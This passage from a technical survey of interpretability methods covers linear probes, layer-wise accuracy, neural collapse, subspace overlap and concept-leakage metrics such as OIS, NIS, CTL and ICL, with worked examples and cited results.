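If all four combinations are equally common in the test set, the answers are 100% accurate for beards and 50% accurate for neckties. The concepts therefore look perfectly separate, even though neckties raise the score. A cross-concept matrix would reveal the overlap if it reported the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen image with a necktie scores higher than one without. That chance is 75%, compared with the 50% expected for an unrelated concept.

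The overlap matters when researchers use the direction to change a network's activations. Moving the activations along (1, 0.6) adds some necktie as well as the beard. Erogullari and colleagues found this kind of side effect in an image generator, where adding the necktie direction to portraits also added moustaches and glasses.

Their remedy is to compute all directions together, with a penalty for any that are not perpendicular. On two image classifiers, this made the directions almost perpendicular with little loss of average AUROC, although the AUROC rose for "pale skin" and fell for "young". In the generator, the new directions added neckties with much less effect on other features. The method is useful for changing one concept at a time, but since the penalty makes the directions perpendicular, their angles are no longer evidence that the network separates the concepts.

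A probe can separate correlated concepts if the training data include enough examples of one without the other. When Mueller and colleagues varied the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain, their probes recovered concepts about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5. In another test, using the past tense and the passive voice, performance dropped sharply once the correlation reached 0.9.

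### Concepts that look separate but respond together

Mueller and colleagues also tested whether they could change one concept in a language model without changing others. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, many of them zero. Each number is called a feature and ideally represents one concept. Most features predicted only one concept, but probes typically needed about ten features to read a concept well.

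For each concept value, the researchers took the feature most strongly correlated with it and set that feature to five times its highest activation in the training data. They used probes on the final layer to measure how the log-odds of every value changed. The intended value usually became more likely, but the log-odds of many unrelated values changed too.

They measured selectivity by dividing a feature's effect on its own value by the sum of its effects on all values of other concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across the two models, three types of autoencoder and two levels of correlation in the training data. At a selectivity of 0.25, a feature's total effect on the other values is four times its effect on its own. There are seven to nine other values, so the average effect on each is about half the effect on the intended value.

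Changing two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. These side effects therefore came from each feature affecting several concepts by itself, not from interactions between features.

The final-layer probes passed the cross-concept accuracy test, so they are less likely to have caused the apparent side effects. However, setting a feature to five times its maximum can push activations far outside the range on which the probes were trained. Smaller changes might be more selective. The log-odds can also shift considerably without changing which value a probe assigns the highest probability.

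### Accuracy from layer to layer

Abdelwahab and colleagues tested probes for ambition on Llama-3-8B, a language model with 32 layers, using only the last token. The probes were about 50% accurate on the input embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer processes them. Accuracy rose to 81% after layer 1, 91% after layer 15 and 92% after layer 32.

Much of the rise in the last-token curve may come from the model copying information about earlier words to the last token, rather than gradually computing whether the text expresses ambition. When the researchers averaged the input embeddings of all tokens, accuracy was already 87%. This average contains no information about word order, so the choice of words is enough to classify most of the texts.

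The researchers argue that longer texts require more than a collection of words. For each concept, they wrote 50 stories of 32 sentences in which only the two sentences linking the paragraphs expressed it. The last-token probe's output rose above 0.5 in those sentences and fell below it afterwards, while a probe on the running average of all tokens did not show this pattern. However, the average came from layer 13, whose activations already reflect context, so the second probe probably failed because 30 unrelated sentences diluted the two relevant ones. Averaging the input embeddings of only the latest sentence would be a fairer test of whether its words are enough.

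Vision-language models show more abrupt changes. Theodoridis and colleagues report accuracy corrected for chance, which can be converted back to ordinary accuracy.

| Concept | Point in the language part of the model | Corrected accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pedestrians, 0 to 4 (Ovis2.5, at 10 metres) | Layer 12 | 67.6% | 74% |
| | Layer 16 | 87.8% | 90% |
| Which of a truck's blinkers is on (several models, short distances) | Before the jump | About 10% | About 55% |
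| | One or two layers later | About 90% | About 95% |

The jump for blinkers depends partly on how the researchers summarised the image. When they averaged over all patches, probes were close to chance on the vision encoder, the part that first processes the image. When they averaged the left and right sides separately, corrected accuracy at 5 metres reached about 85% in Ovis2.5 and 73% in Qwen3-VL. The vision encoder therefore already had much of the information, but probes needed to know roughly where the patches were to read it. The language part later made it readable without those positions.

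A rising curve generally shows that a concept becomes easier for a linear probe to read. It does not show that the network has gained information about the image, since later layers can only use what earlier ones pass on. A falling curve may mean that the network has discarded the concept or that it represents the concept in a way a linear probe can't read. To look for a merger of red lights and pedestrians, researchers could train probes at each layer to distinguish images containing only a red light from those containing only a pedestrian. Separate probes for each concept might not reveal the merger, because both could remain fairly accurate on other images.

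The layer at which a concept appears also varies between models. Palit and colleagues looked for the steepest rise in the average probe score on examples that contained the concept. For truthfulness, this rise came at layer 14 in Gemma-2-2B but at layer 1 in Llama-3.2-1B. The probe scores are raw values, not accuracies, so they can rise simply because the activations become larger.

Correlations in the test data can distort a curve too. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) examined a skin-cancer classifier trained only on images without an artificial microscope overlay. They added the overlay to test images, placing it more and more often on those showing melanoma. As the correlation between overlay and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the overlay's share of the total probe scores in the last two layers rose to as much as 12%. A probe can predict the overlay by detecting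 melanoma, even if the layer contains no information about the overlay.

Rane and colleagues argue that probe scores are not comparable across layers and propose dividing up the variation in each layer's activations instead. Their method, ICON, calculates how much of that variation each concept explains, given the other concepts and the label, and how much remains unexplained. ICON attributed less than 1% of the variation to the overlay in the last two layers of this classifier. In a classifier trained with the overlay on 40% of melanoma images, the overlay's share stayed large up to the output. When several concepts could explain the same variation, ICON assigns it to the strongest of them, which prevents many false alarms but could hide a weaker concept that the network also uses.

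### Checking what the probe contributes

A probe might learn a concept from its training examples instead of finding it in the network. To check for this, Abdelwahab and colleagues randomised either the labels or the input tokens in the training data and then tested the probes on the original test set. Accuracy fell to about 50% in every layer and model.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because random training labels contain no information about the true test labels. We would expect even a very powerful probe to score 50%. The check can expose errors in the experiment, such as test examples leaking into training, but it can't show how much the probe learned by itself.

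John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced a stricter control task in 2019. They gave each word a random label and kept it the same in training and testing, so a probe could succeed by memorising each word's label. They then subtracted the probe's accuracy on this task from its accuracy on the real one. If a probe scores 92% on the real task and 85% on the control, its high accuracy is weak evidence about the network. Memorisation is a less likely explanation if the control score is 55%.

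Limiting the size of the probe is another check. Before training the probe, Abdelwahab and colleagues compressed the activations with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which they vary most. The table gives the accuracy of the last-token probes for ambition in Llama-3-8B.

| Layer | 20 parameters | 40 parameters | 80 parameters | 4,096 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 75% | 82% | 81% |
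| 15 | 74% | 78% | 80% | 91% |
| 32 | 73% | 84% | 88% | 92% |

A probe with only 40 parameters still reaches at least 75%, so detecting the concept does not require thousands. The loss of 11 percentage points at layer 15 with 80 parameters is harder to interpret. The full probe may have used its extra parameters to learn more of the task, or compression may have removed directions that vary little overall but carry information about ambition.

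Even with these checks, a probe may rely on words or image details that happen to accompany the concept. Comparison with the input embeddings addresses part of this problem, and here it raises the baseline from 50% to 87%. Testing on a different kind of data addresses another part. Theodoridis and colleagues applied probes trained on simulated images to real photographs of traffic. Accuracy was 82% to 98% for the presence of a pedestrian and 62% to 90% for the number of pedestrians, although the counting test used only 52 photographs.

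## Geometric measures of overlap between concepts across layers

Probe accuracy shows whether a layer contains enough information to recognise a concept, but not how far apart two concepts lie in that layer or whether they share directions.

### Perfect probes for overlapping concepts

Suppose a layer has only two activation values. A red light adds (1, 0) to them and a pedestrian adds (0.8, 0.6). The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so they are only 37° apart, but linear probes can still detect both concepts without error.

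| Image contains | Activations | Red-light probe: first value − 4/3 × second value | Pedestrian probe: second value / 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Red light | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | (0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 1 |
| Both | (1.8, 0.6) | 1 | 1 |

The overlap matters when the activations contain noise. Dividing by 0.6 multiplies any noise in the second value by about 1.7. If the pedestrian direction were (0.995, 0.1), only 6° from the red-light direction, the probe would multiply that noise by 10. Geometric measures can therefore show that two concepts are easy to confuse even when probe accuracy is still perfect.

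Overlap of this kind is common in language models. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) examined 108 arithmetic concepts, such as carries and the last digit of the answer, in five layers of three models. It counted a concept as decodable if the average activations for its different values differed by more than chance, which was true in 89% of the 1,620 combinations of model, layer and concept. Yet 78% to 91% of concept pairs, depending on the model and task, were clearly closer together than random directions would be. Some of this overlap comes from arithmetic itself. In 23 × 17, for example, the product 3 × 7 = 21 determines both the last digit of the answer and the carry.

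### Neural collapse and concept collapse

Concept collapse, in which different concepts become one, differs from neural collapse, in which examples of the same class contract to a point and the classes move apart. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) found neural collapse in the last hidden layer of image classifiers when they continued training after the training error had practically vanished. They observed it with three architectures on seven datasets.

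Two quantities distinguish them:

- Within-class covariance: Σ_W = average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over all examples
- Between-class covariance: Σ_B = average of (μ_c − μ)(μ_c − μ)ᵀ over all classes

Here h is the list of activations for one example, μ_c is the average for its class, and μ is the overall average. The sum of the diagonal of Σ_W is the average squared distance of examples from their class average. The sum of the diagonal of Σ_B is the average squared distance of class averages from the overall average.

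Suppose four images of red lights have the activations (1, 0), (3, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1), and four images of pedestrians have the same activations with the first number negated. The table shows how each kind of collapse would change these activations.

| | Average for red lights | Average for pedestrians | Distance of each image from its average | Within-class spread | Between-class spread | Within / between |
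|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Neural collapse | (3, 0) | (−3, 0) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 9 | 0.001 |
| Concept collapse | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |

Neural collapse makes the two concepts easier to separate, whereas concept collapse gives every red-light image the same activations as a pedestrian image, so no probe can distinguish them.

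Researchers usually report a variant of this ratio, NC1 = tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C, where C is the number of classes and † denotes the pseudo-inverse, which inverts Σ_B only in directions where the class averages differ. NC1 is 0.0625 at the starting point and 0.0003 after neural collapse. It is 0 under perfect neural collapse, but it is also 0 if the class averages coincide exactly, because Σ_B† is then 0. Evaluators therefore also need to check the distances between classes. Under full neural collapse, the class averages are equally far apart, and after subtracting the overall average, any two have a cosine similarity of −1/(C − 1). For three classes this is −0.5, an angle of 120°, whereas two merged classes would have a similarity of 1.

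In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) measured NC1 in networks with six hidden layers. During training, NC1 in the last hidden layer fell from 1.25 to 0.004 on handwritten digits and from 21.3 to 0.034 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In trained networks, NC1 was also lower in deeper layers, which agrees with the earlier findings cited in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026).

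A different measure of spread rose in the same networks. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto split each class into two random halves and compared the correlations between units in each half. By the end of training, the halves differed 14 to 242 times as much as at the start, depending on the dataset. Correlations do not depend on the size of the variation, so small irregularities may dominate them once the examples have contracted. Units that were silent for entire classes explain part of the rise, but the measure still rose after the researchers corrected for them.

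Neural collapse can also cause concept collapse. If a driving network learns only the labels "stop" and "go", red lights and pedestrians belong to the same class. If all "stop" images contracted to one point, the two concepts would merge. Real networks only approach this limit, and a probe can still detect a tiny difference between the concepts if the remaining noise is even smaller. The concepts may also remain distinct in earlier layers.

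### Overlap between subspaces

A concept with many values, such as a profession, usually needs several directions, which together span a subspace. To compare two subspaces, researchers describe each by k perpendicular directions of length 1, written as the columns of U_A and U_B. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, use this formula:

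Overlap(A, B) = ‖U_AᵀU_B‖² / k

The numerator is the sum of the squared cosines between every direction in A and every direction in B. The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. The floor and a wall of a room share one line and are otherwise perpendicular, so their overlap is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. For subspaces of unequal size, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) divides by the smaller number of dimensions, so a score of 1 means the larger subspace contains the smaller one.

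Overlap is also the average share of squared length that A's directions lose when subspace B is removed. With ten directions per concept, *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) reports an overlap of about 0.19 between sentiment and political leaning and 0.34 between sentiment and depression. Completely removing the ten sentiment directions would therefore remove about 19% of the political subspace and 34% of the depression subspace.

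Two random k-dimensional subspaces have an average overlap of k/d, where d is the number of activation values. An overlap of 0.5 is below chance for two planes in three-dimensional space, where k/d is 2/3, but far above chance in a language model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compared subspaces with four dimensions out of 5,120, for which chance is 0.00078. The subspaces for a model's persona had an overlap of 0.513 across subject areas such as medicine and finance, about 657 times chance. The overlap was 0.801 for writing style and 0.455 for topic. Real activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so almost any pair of subspaces can exceed the random baseline. Comparisons with other concepts are therefore more informative.

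The measured subspace also depends on the choice of examples and reference point. Comparing positive with negative sentences can give a different sentiment subspace from comparing positive with neutral ones. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues fitted 20 directions to positive reviews in the language model OLMo 3 and tested them on new kinds of reviews. The directions captured 21.8% of the difference between positive and negative reviews when the researchers first subtracted the average of the positive reviews, and 48.3% when they subtracted a centre shared with the negative ones.

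### Retention, leakage, purity and interference

Overlap describes the angles between subspaces but not what a probe can read from them. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, propose four measures of how well a subspace captures one concept and excludes another:

- Retention is the accuracy of a probe that reads the concept from its own subspace. It should be high.
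- Leakage is the accuracy of a probe that reads the same concept from the activations after the researchers have removed the subspace. It should be low. Leakage in concept bottleneck models is a different problem.
- Purity is the error rate of a probe that tries to read another concept from the subspace. It should be high.
- Interference is the error rate of a probe for the other concept after the removal. It should be low.

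Naowarat and colleagues applied the measures to gender and profession in BERT, an older language model, using short biographies labelled with two genders and 28 professions. They located each subspace in two ways, first from the weights of a logistic regression probe and then with LEACE, a method designed to erase a concept so that no linear probe can recover it from the data used for fitting. They used three separate sets of biographies, one to fit the subspaces, one to train the probes and one to test them.

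| Subspace | Method | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Logistic regression | 99.3% | 98.7% | 70.0% | 25.5% |
| | LEACE | 99.3% | 58.6% | 70.0% | 26.5% |
| | Best-case reference | 99.1% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 25.3% |
| Profession | Logistic regression | 77.7% | 63.8% | 13.5% | 0.8% |
| | LEACE | 76.0% | 30.0% | 26.6% | 15.1% |
| | Best-case reference | 74.7% | 30.0% | 46.5% | 0.9% |

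The reference values come from probes on the full activations and from always predicting the most common answer. A probe on a small subspace can slightly exceed them because it generalises better.

The gender subspace found by logistic regression is enough to identify gender almost perfectly, but so is the rest of the representation. BERT evidently encodes gender redundantly, and the probe found only part of that encoding. Measuring the angle between this direction and another concept's would therefore reveal little about gender as a whole. The LEACE subspace identifies gender equally well, but removing it reduces gender accuracy to only about five points above the 53.5% achieved by always guessing the more common gender.

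The relationship between gender and profession is asymmetric. A probe cannot read profession from the gender subspace, and removing that subspace barely affects profession, so by this measure the two concepts look almost independent. But a probe can read gender from the LEACE profession subspace with 73.4% accuracy, and removing that subspace raises the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. A single direction has too little room to encode 28 professions, so the gender subspace was almost certain to have high purity. The low purity of the profession subspace may partly reflect a correlation between gender and profession in the biographies.

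The size of the subspace affects all four measures. Naowarat and colleagues used recordings of 1,172 people to find a subspace for speaker identity in HuBERT, a speech model, then tested it on new speakers. Enlarging the subspace from 40 to 700 of the 768 dimensions cut leakage from 39.7% to 3.7%. But purity with respect to phones, the individual sounds of speech, fell from 89.0% to 13.9%, and interference rose from 12.4% to 36.6%. A claim that two concepts occupy separate subspaces therefore needs to include the sizes of the subspaces.

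### Separation from layer to layer

In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) tracked how strongly concepts overlap at different depths. They used 1,000 visual concepts from annotated photographs and more than 1,000 textual ones, most of them groups of related words in different contexts. For each concept, they took 50 examples and drew a region around them, called a capsule, which includes all activations within a certain angle of the average direction and within a certain range of lengths.

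They then tested the capsules on new examples with and without the concept. If ρ⁺ is the share of examples with the concept that fall inside and ρ⁻ the share of examples without it, the disentanglement score is:

Dis = ρ⁺ / (ρ⁺ + ρ⁻)

A score of 1 means that the capsule excludes all other examples, and 0.5 means that it admits them just as often.

| Model and concepts | Share of new examples inside (ρ⁺) | Disentanglement |
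|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, visual | 0.941 | 0.551 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, vision encoder | 0.946 | 0.504 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, groups of words | 0.950 | 0.786 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, annotated meanings | 0.937 | 0.566 |

These are averages over all layers. In several vision encoders, disentanglement rose sharply towards the final layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model, it generally fell in later layers, especially for groups of words.

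The averages for visual concepts are close to 0.5, so the late rise starts from heavily overlapping regions. CLIP's score implies that a typical capsule contains roughly 77% of images without the concept, compared with 26% for groups of words. Probes could still separate the concepts, because a capsule is drawn around the examples of one concept without regard to the others, and one unusual example can widen it considerably. When Tang and colleagues tightened the boundaries to the 80th percentile, disentanglement rose by 0.06 for visual concepts and by 0.14 to 0.20 for textual ones, but the capsules missed about a third more of the new examples.

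Tang and colleagues compare the late separation of visual concepts to neural collapse. The resemblance is loose, because *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists conditions for neural collapse that include training past zero error and having at most one more class than dimensions, and CLIP was not trained to sort images into these 1,000 concepts. For text, the high early scores partly result from how the researchers defined the concepts. Early layers mostly represent the current word, so examples of the same word are close together. Later layers add context and information for predicting the next word, which can spread those examples out without merging any meanings.

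Other concepts in language models separate with depth. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) measures the cosine similarity of activations at the query token between prompts about different relations of the same subject. Similarity was high in early layers, where the shared subject dominated, and fell in later layers as the model distinguished the relations. Whether concepts become more or less entangled with depth therefore depends on the concept and the token position.

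HuBERT shows why a profile needs more than one measure. Probes identify speakers best from its early layers, but leakage is also highest there, so high probe accuracy doesn't mean that a layer isolates speaker identity well. Naowarat and colleagues found no layer in which a small subspace contained most of the information about new speakers. Removing the speaker subspace hardly affected phones in any layer.

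### Clear and ambiguous topics

Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, tested whether language models separate topics less when people find those topics harder to tell apart. They compared computer science with Shakespeare, information security with the theory of computation, and hateful with non-hateful tweets about the 2020 US election. For each topic, they averaged the final-layer activations over the words of 100 sentences.

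They divided the average cosine distance between sentences from different topics by the average within a topic, so a ratio of 1 means no separation. They also compared how the activations vary within each topic:

F = ‖Σ₁ − Σ₂‖ / average of ‖Σ₁‖ and ‖Σ₂‖

Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices of the two topics, and F is 0 if they are identical. The researchers obtained p-values by shuffling the topic labels 1,000 times and recomputing F each time. The table gives the result for GPT-OSS-20B first, then for BERT-large.

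| Topics | Distance ratio | Covariance difference F | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.406 / 1.487 | 1.238 / 1.267 | < 0.001 / < 0.001 |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.358 / 1.505 | 1.268 / 1.195 | < 0.001 / < 0.001 |
| Hateful and non-hateful tweets | 1.012 / 1.012 | 0.416 / 0.492 | 0.025 / 0.130 |

The academic topics are clearly separate in both models, but the tweets are almost indistinguishable by average distance and differ little in covariance. Adding an instruction to classify the text did not help, and for the tweets, F fell to 0.389 in GPT-OSS-20B and 0.483 in BERT.

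Separation did not decline steadily from clear to ambiguous topics. In BERT, the two branches of computer science were slightly further apart than computer science and Shakespeare. The sources of the sentences may explain much of the contrast with the tweets. The academic sentences are mostly textbook-style definitions full of technical terms, which differ from Shakespeare quotations in style as well as subject. Ponde and colleagues took all the tweets from the same platform and event so that differences in source would not be mistaken for differences in hatefulness, but they controlled the academic pairs less strictly.

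A ratio near 1 also does not prove that a model has merged two concepts. Suppose the activations for two topics differ by exactly 2 in one direction, and each topic varies only in the other directions, with a total variance of 100. The average squared distance between sentences is then 200 within a topic and 204 across topics, so the ratio of typical distances is about 1.01, yet a probe could separate the topics perfectly. Ponde and colleagues likewise caution that a lack of separation does not make classification impossible. Using a probe on the same activations, or testing earlier layers and individual tokens, would help determine whether the distinction is absent or just small compared with the other variation between tweets.

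Tests on image classifiers show that the measured spread of a single concept depends on the dataset. Street scenes from Turkey produced clearly different activation patterns from Indian ones, although both show roads, so an evaluator who measured the spread of "road" on Indian images alone would underestimate it. Standing and sleeping cats, however, produced almost the same pattern.

### When overlap is harmless

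Two features can share a single dimension and remain readable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Suppose one activation value is +1 for a red light, −1 for a pedestrian and 0 for neither. A later layer can recover the red light with ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative values with zero, and the pedestrian by reversing the sign before applying ReLU. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel out, which happens in one image in 10,000 if each independently appears in 1% of images. A purely linear readout of either feature leaves at least half of that feature's variance unexplained, although a probe with a threshold would classify most images correctly.

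Overlap can help when concepts tend to occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress and reconstruct lists of the words in Wikipedia passages, using a 10,000-word vocabulary. The networks gave similar directions to words that often occurred together, so "December" helped them reconstruct "Christmas". This arrangement was more common when the compressed layer was small or training penalised large weights. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) uses the term "structural interference" for overlap that reflects how concepts relate, and distinguishes it from "incidental interference".

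Overlap can also be a sign that a network reuses the same computation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that in Llama, the subspaces for the same quantity in different tasks overlapped more around layers 16 to 20, close to where the important computation happens.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether a model uses directions that concepts share. The activations for different values of an arithmetic concept often lie along a curve. In 81% of 1,330 cases, removing the directions of related concepts weakened the evidence for the curve, so the researchers attributed the curve to those concepts. They then erased the curve's directions and measured the effect on the model's answer. The effect was substantial in 42% of the cases attributed to related concepts and in 41% of the rest, so the model relied on shared directions about as often as on separate ones.

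Overlap is mainly a risk when concepts stop occurring together as they did in training. If most pedestrians in a driving network's training images appear at red lights, similar directions for the two concepts can improve its readings on familiar streets. When someone crosses a road with no traffic light, the same overlap wrongly raises the network's reading for a red light. Measuring the overlap identifies pairs at risk, but testing whether the network makes this error requires images that contain one concept without the other.

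## Concept leakage: accurate concepts that carry information about others

Accuracy, F1 and collapse (Cls) are all computed from definite predictions, which evaluators usually obtain by comparing a score with a threshold of 0.5. The inference layer of a concept bottleneck model normally receives the score itself, which can contain more information than the prediction. Concept leakage is information in a learned concept's score that the concept's true value does not carry. This differs from the leakage that remains after removing a subspace.

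Suppose red lights and pedestrians occur independently in the driving task, each in half of the images. The model's pedestrian score is always exactly right, and its red-light score takes four values.

| Image contains | Red-light score | Prediction for "red light" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | Absent |
| Pedestrian | 0.4 | Absent |
| Red light | 0.6 | Present |
| Both | 0.9 | Present |

Every prediction is correct, so concept accuracy and F1 are 1. The model predicts all four combinations, so Cls is 0. But scores of 0.6 and 0.9 both mean "red light present", and the difference between them reveals whether there is a pedestrian. The inference layer could output "stop" whenever the red-light score exceeds 0.25, without using the pedestrian concept. If a user then set the red-light score to its true value of 0 in an image with only a pedestrian, the car would drive on.

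Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues observed this pattern in trained models in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), using the same rule that the label is 1 if either of two concepts is present. They compared a hard model, which trains its two parts separately and passes on only 0s and 1s, with soft models, which train both parts together and pass on probabilities. Joint training minimises λ × concept loss + label loss, so a small λ puts little weight on the concepts. With λ = 1, the soft model had essentially the same concept accuracy and F1 as the hard one, but its scores for one concept also varied with the other concept and the label. With λ = 0.01, the scores resembled the label more than the concept.

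### The oracle impurity score

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, proposed the oracle impurity score (OIS) to detect information about one concept in another's score. For k concepts, the calculation has four steps:

1. For every pair of concepts i and j, train a small nonlinear network to predict the true value of j from the learned score of i alone.
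2. Measure each network's AUROC on new inputs, where 0.5 means no information and 1 means perfect separation. Enter the results in a matrix with a row for each learned concept and a column for each true one.
3. Build a second matrix in the same way, but predict from the true values instead of the learned scores.
4. Subtract the second matrix from the first, add up the squares of all the differences, take the square root and multiply it by 2/k.

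In the driving example, the matrices are:

| | Predicting "red light" | Predicting "pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|
| Learned red-light score | 1 | 1 |
| Learned pedestrian score | 0.5 | 1 |
| True red-light value | 1 | 0.5 |
| True pedestrian value | 0.5 | 1 |

Only one cell differs, by 0.5, so OIS is (2/2) × 0.5 = 0.5. A model without leakage or errors would score 0.

The comparison with true values matters because many concepts are naturally correlated. In birds, for example, grey wings often go with grey tails (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2024, *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*). If two concepts each occur in half of the images and have the same value in 80% of them, the true value of one predicts the other with an AUROC of 0.8. A learned concept that also reaches 0.8 adds nothing to OIS, but one that reaches 1 must carry extra information about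 the other concept.

OIS ignores the sign of the differences, so it also rises when a learned concept contains too little information. Two independent concepts with random errors in 10% of images would have an OIS of about 0.14 even without leakage. The score is therefore easiest to interpret when concept accuracy is high.

To test OIS, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues constructed two sets of scores for five mildly correlated concepts. Both sets used values of 0.95 to 1 for "present" and 0 to 0.05 for "absent". In the clean set, the exact value within each range was random. In the leaky set, they divided each range into 16 intervals and used the choice of interval to encode which of the other four concepts were present. OIS was 0.05 for the clean set and 0.23 for the leaky one. The mutual information gap, an older measure of how well representations separate factors, was 0.999 for both. A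 perfect classifier could determine all five concepts from any single leaky score, which would give an OIS of about 0.75. The small networks must have missed most of the hidden information, so a low OIS does not rule out leakage.

In another test, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a model on images of simple shapes whose background colour often depended on the label. On images without the coloured backgrounds, the model recognised the concepts about as accurately as one trained on normal images, but it predicted the labels poorly. Its OIS was also higher than the other model's, which is consistent with its concept scores carrying information about the background colour.

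### The niche impurity score

Several concepts can together carry information that none of them carries alone. Suppose small variations in the red-light score encode a random bit, and variations in the green-light score encode the same bit if there is a pedestrian and the opposite bit otherwise. Neither score alone predicts whether there is a pedestrian, so OIS is 0, but comparing the two scores always reveals it.

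Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed the niche impurity score (NIS) for such cases. For each true concept, it works as follows:

1. Put every learned concept whose correlation with the true one exceeds a threshold β, ignoring the sign, into a group called the niche.
2. Hide the niche from a classifier and measure how well it can predict the true concept from the remaining learned concepts, again by AUROC.
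3. Average the result over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1.

A score of 0.5 means that the concepts outside the niches contain no information about the true concepts, and a score of 1 means that they identify the true concepts perfectly.

Unlike OIS, NIS does not include a comparison with the true values, so natural correlations between concepts raise it. Suppose two concepts match in 80% of images (a correlation of 0.6) and a model predicts both perfectly. For thresholds up to 0.6, both learned concepts are in the niche and the AUROC is 0.5. Above 0.6, the other concept is outside the niche and has an AUROC of 0.8. NIS is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62, even though the model has no leakage.

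Leakage can even lower NIS. Suppose the red-light score takes the four values from the driving example, and the pedestrian score follows the same pattern with the two concepts swapped. Each score then fully determines both concepts. But each has a correlation of 0.83 with the other concept, so it stays in that concept's niche until the threshold reaches 0.83. NIS falls to 0.83 × 0.5 + 0.17 × 1 ≈ 0.58, while OIS correctly rises from 0 to 0.28.

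Parisini and colleagues found such a reversal in trained models. They compared pairs of models with similar accuracy but different amounts of leakage. NIS appeared anticorrelated with leakage and with the accuracy lost when they replaced the learned concepts with true ones. It was also high for hard models, which have no leakage by design. The comparison covered only three pairs, but together with the calculation above it gives a good reason not to use NIS alone.

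### Scores based on mutual information

Parisini and colleagues propose two scores based on mutual information, I(A; B), which is the reduction in uncertainty about A from learning B. If Cᵢ is a learned concept's score, Gᵢ its true value and Y the label, the concepts-task leakage (CTL) of one concept is:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Cᵢ; Y) − I(Gᵢ; Y)] / H(Y))

The interconcept leakage (ICL) of two concepts is:

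ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) / √(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ)) − I(Gᵢ; Gⱼ) / √(H(Gᵢ)H(Gⱼ)))

H is entropy. Both formulas subtract the information that the true values already carry. Dividing by entropies keeps both scores between 0 and 1. The overall scores are averages over concepts and pairs of concepts.

In the driving example, the car must stop in three quarters of the images, so the uncertainty H(Y) is 0.81 bits. Knowing the true red-light value removes 0.31 bits of this uncertainty, and knowing the leaky score removes all of it. CTL is (0.81 − 0.31) / 0.81 ≈ 0.62 for "red light" and 0 for "pedestrian", so the average is 0.31.

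The table compares this model with a clean one and with two models whose concepts are wrong. The "swapped" model exchanges red lights and pedestrians, and the "merged" model reports both as red lights.

| Model | Concept accuracy | Concept F1 | Cls | OIS | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaky red-light score | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Swapped | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
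| Merged | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.31 | Undefined |

Accuracy, F1 and Cls do not detect the leakage, and CTL and ICL do not detect the swap. CTL is the same for the leaky and merged models because the red-light score perfectly indicates "stop" in both. Only the other scores show whether the concepts became worse in the process. ICL is undefined for the merged model because its pedestrian score never varies and so has zero entropy. An evaluator therefore needs accuracy or F1 to check that the concepts match their names, Cls to find lost values, and a leakage score to check the continuous outputs.

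Evidence from trained models supports the distinction. The last column of the table below gives the accuracy lost to leakage when Parisini and colleagues replaced all learned concepts with the true ones. This loss is measured relative to an inference layer trained directly on true concepts. A logit model passes on unbounded scores instead of probabilities.

| Task | Model | Concept accuracy | Concept F1 | Label accuracy | Accuracy lost |
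|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic table of numbers | Soft, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| | Logit, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
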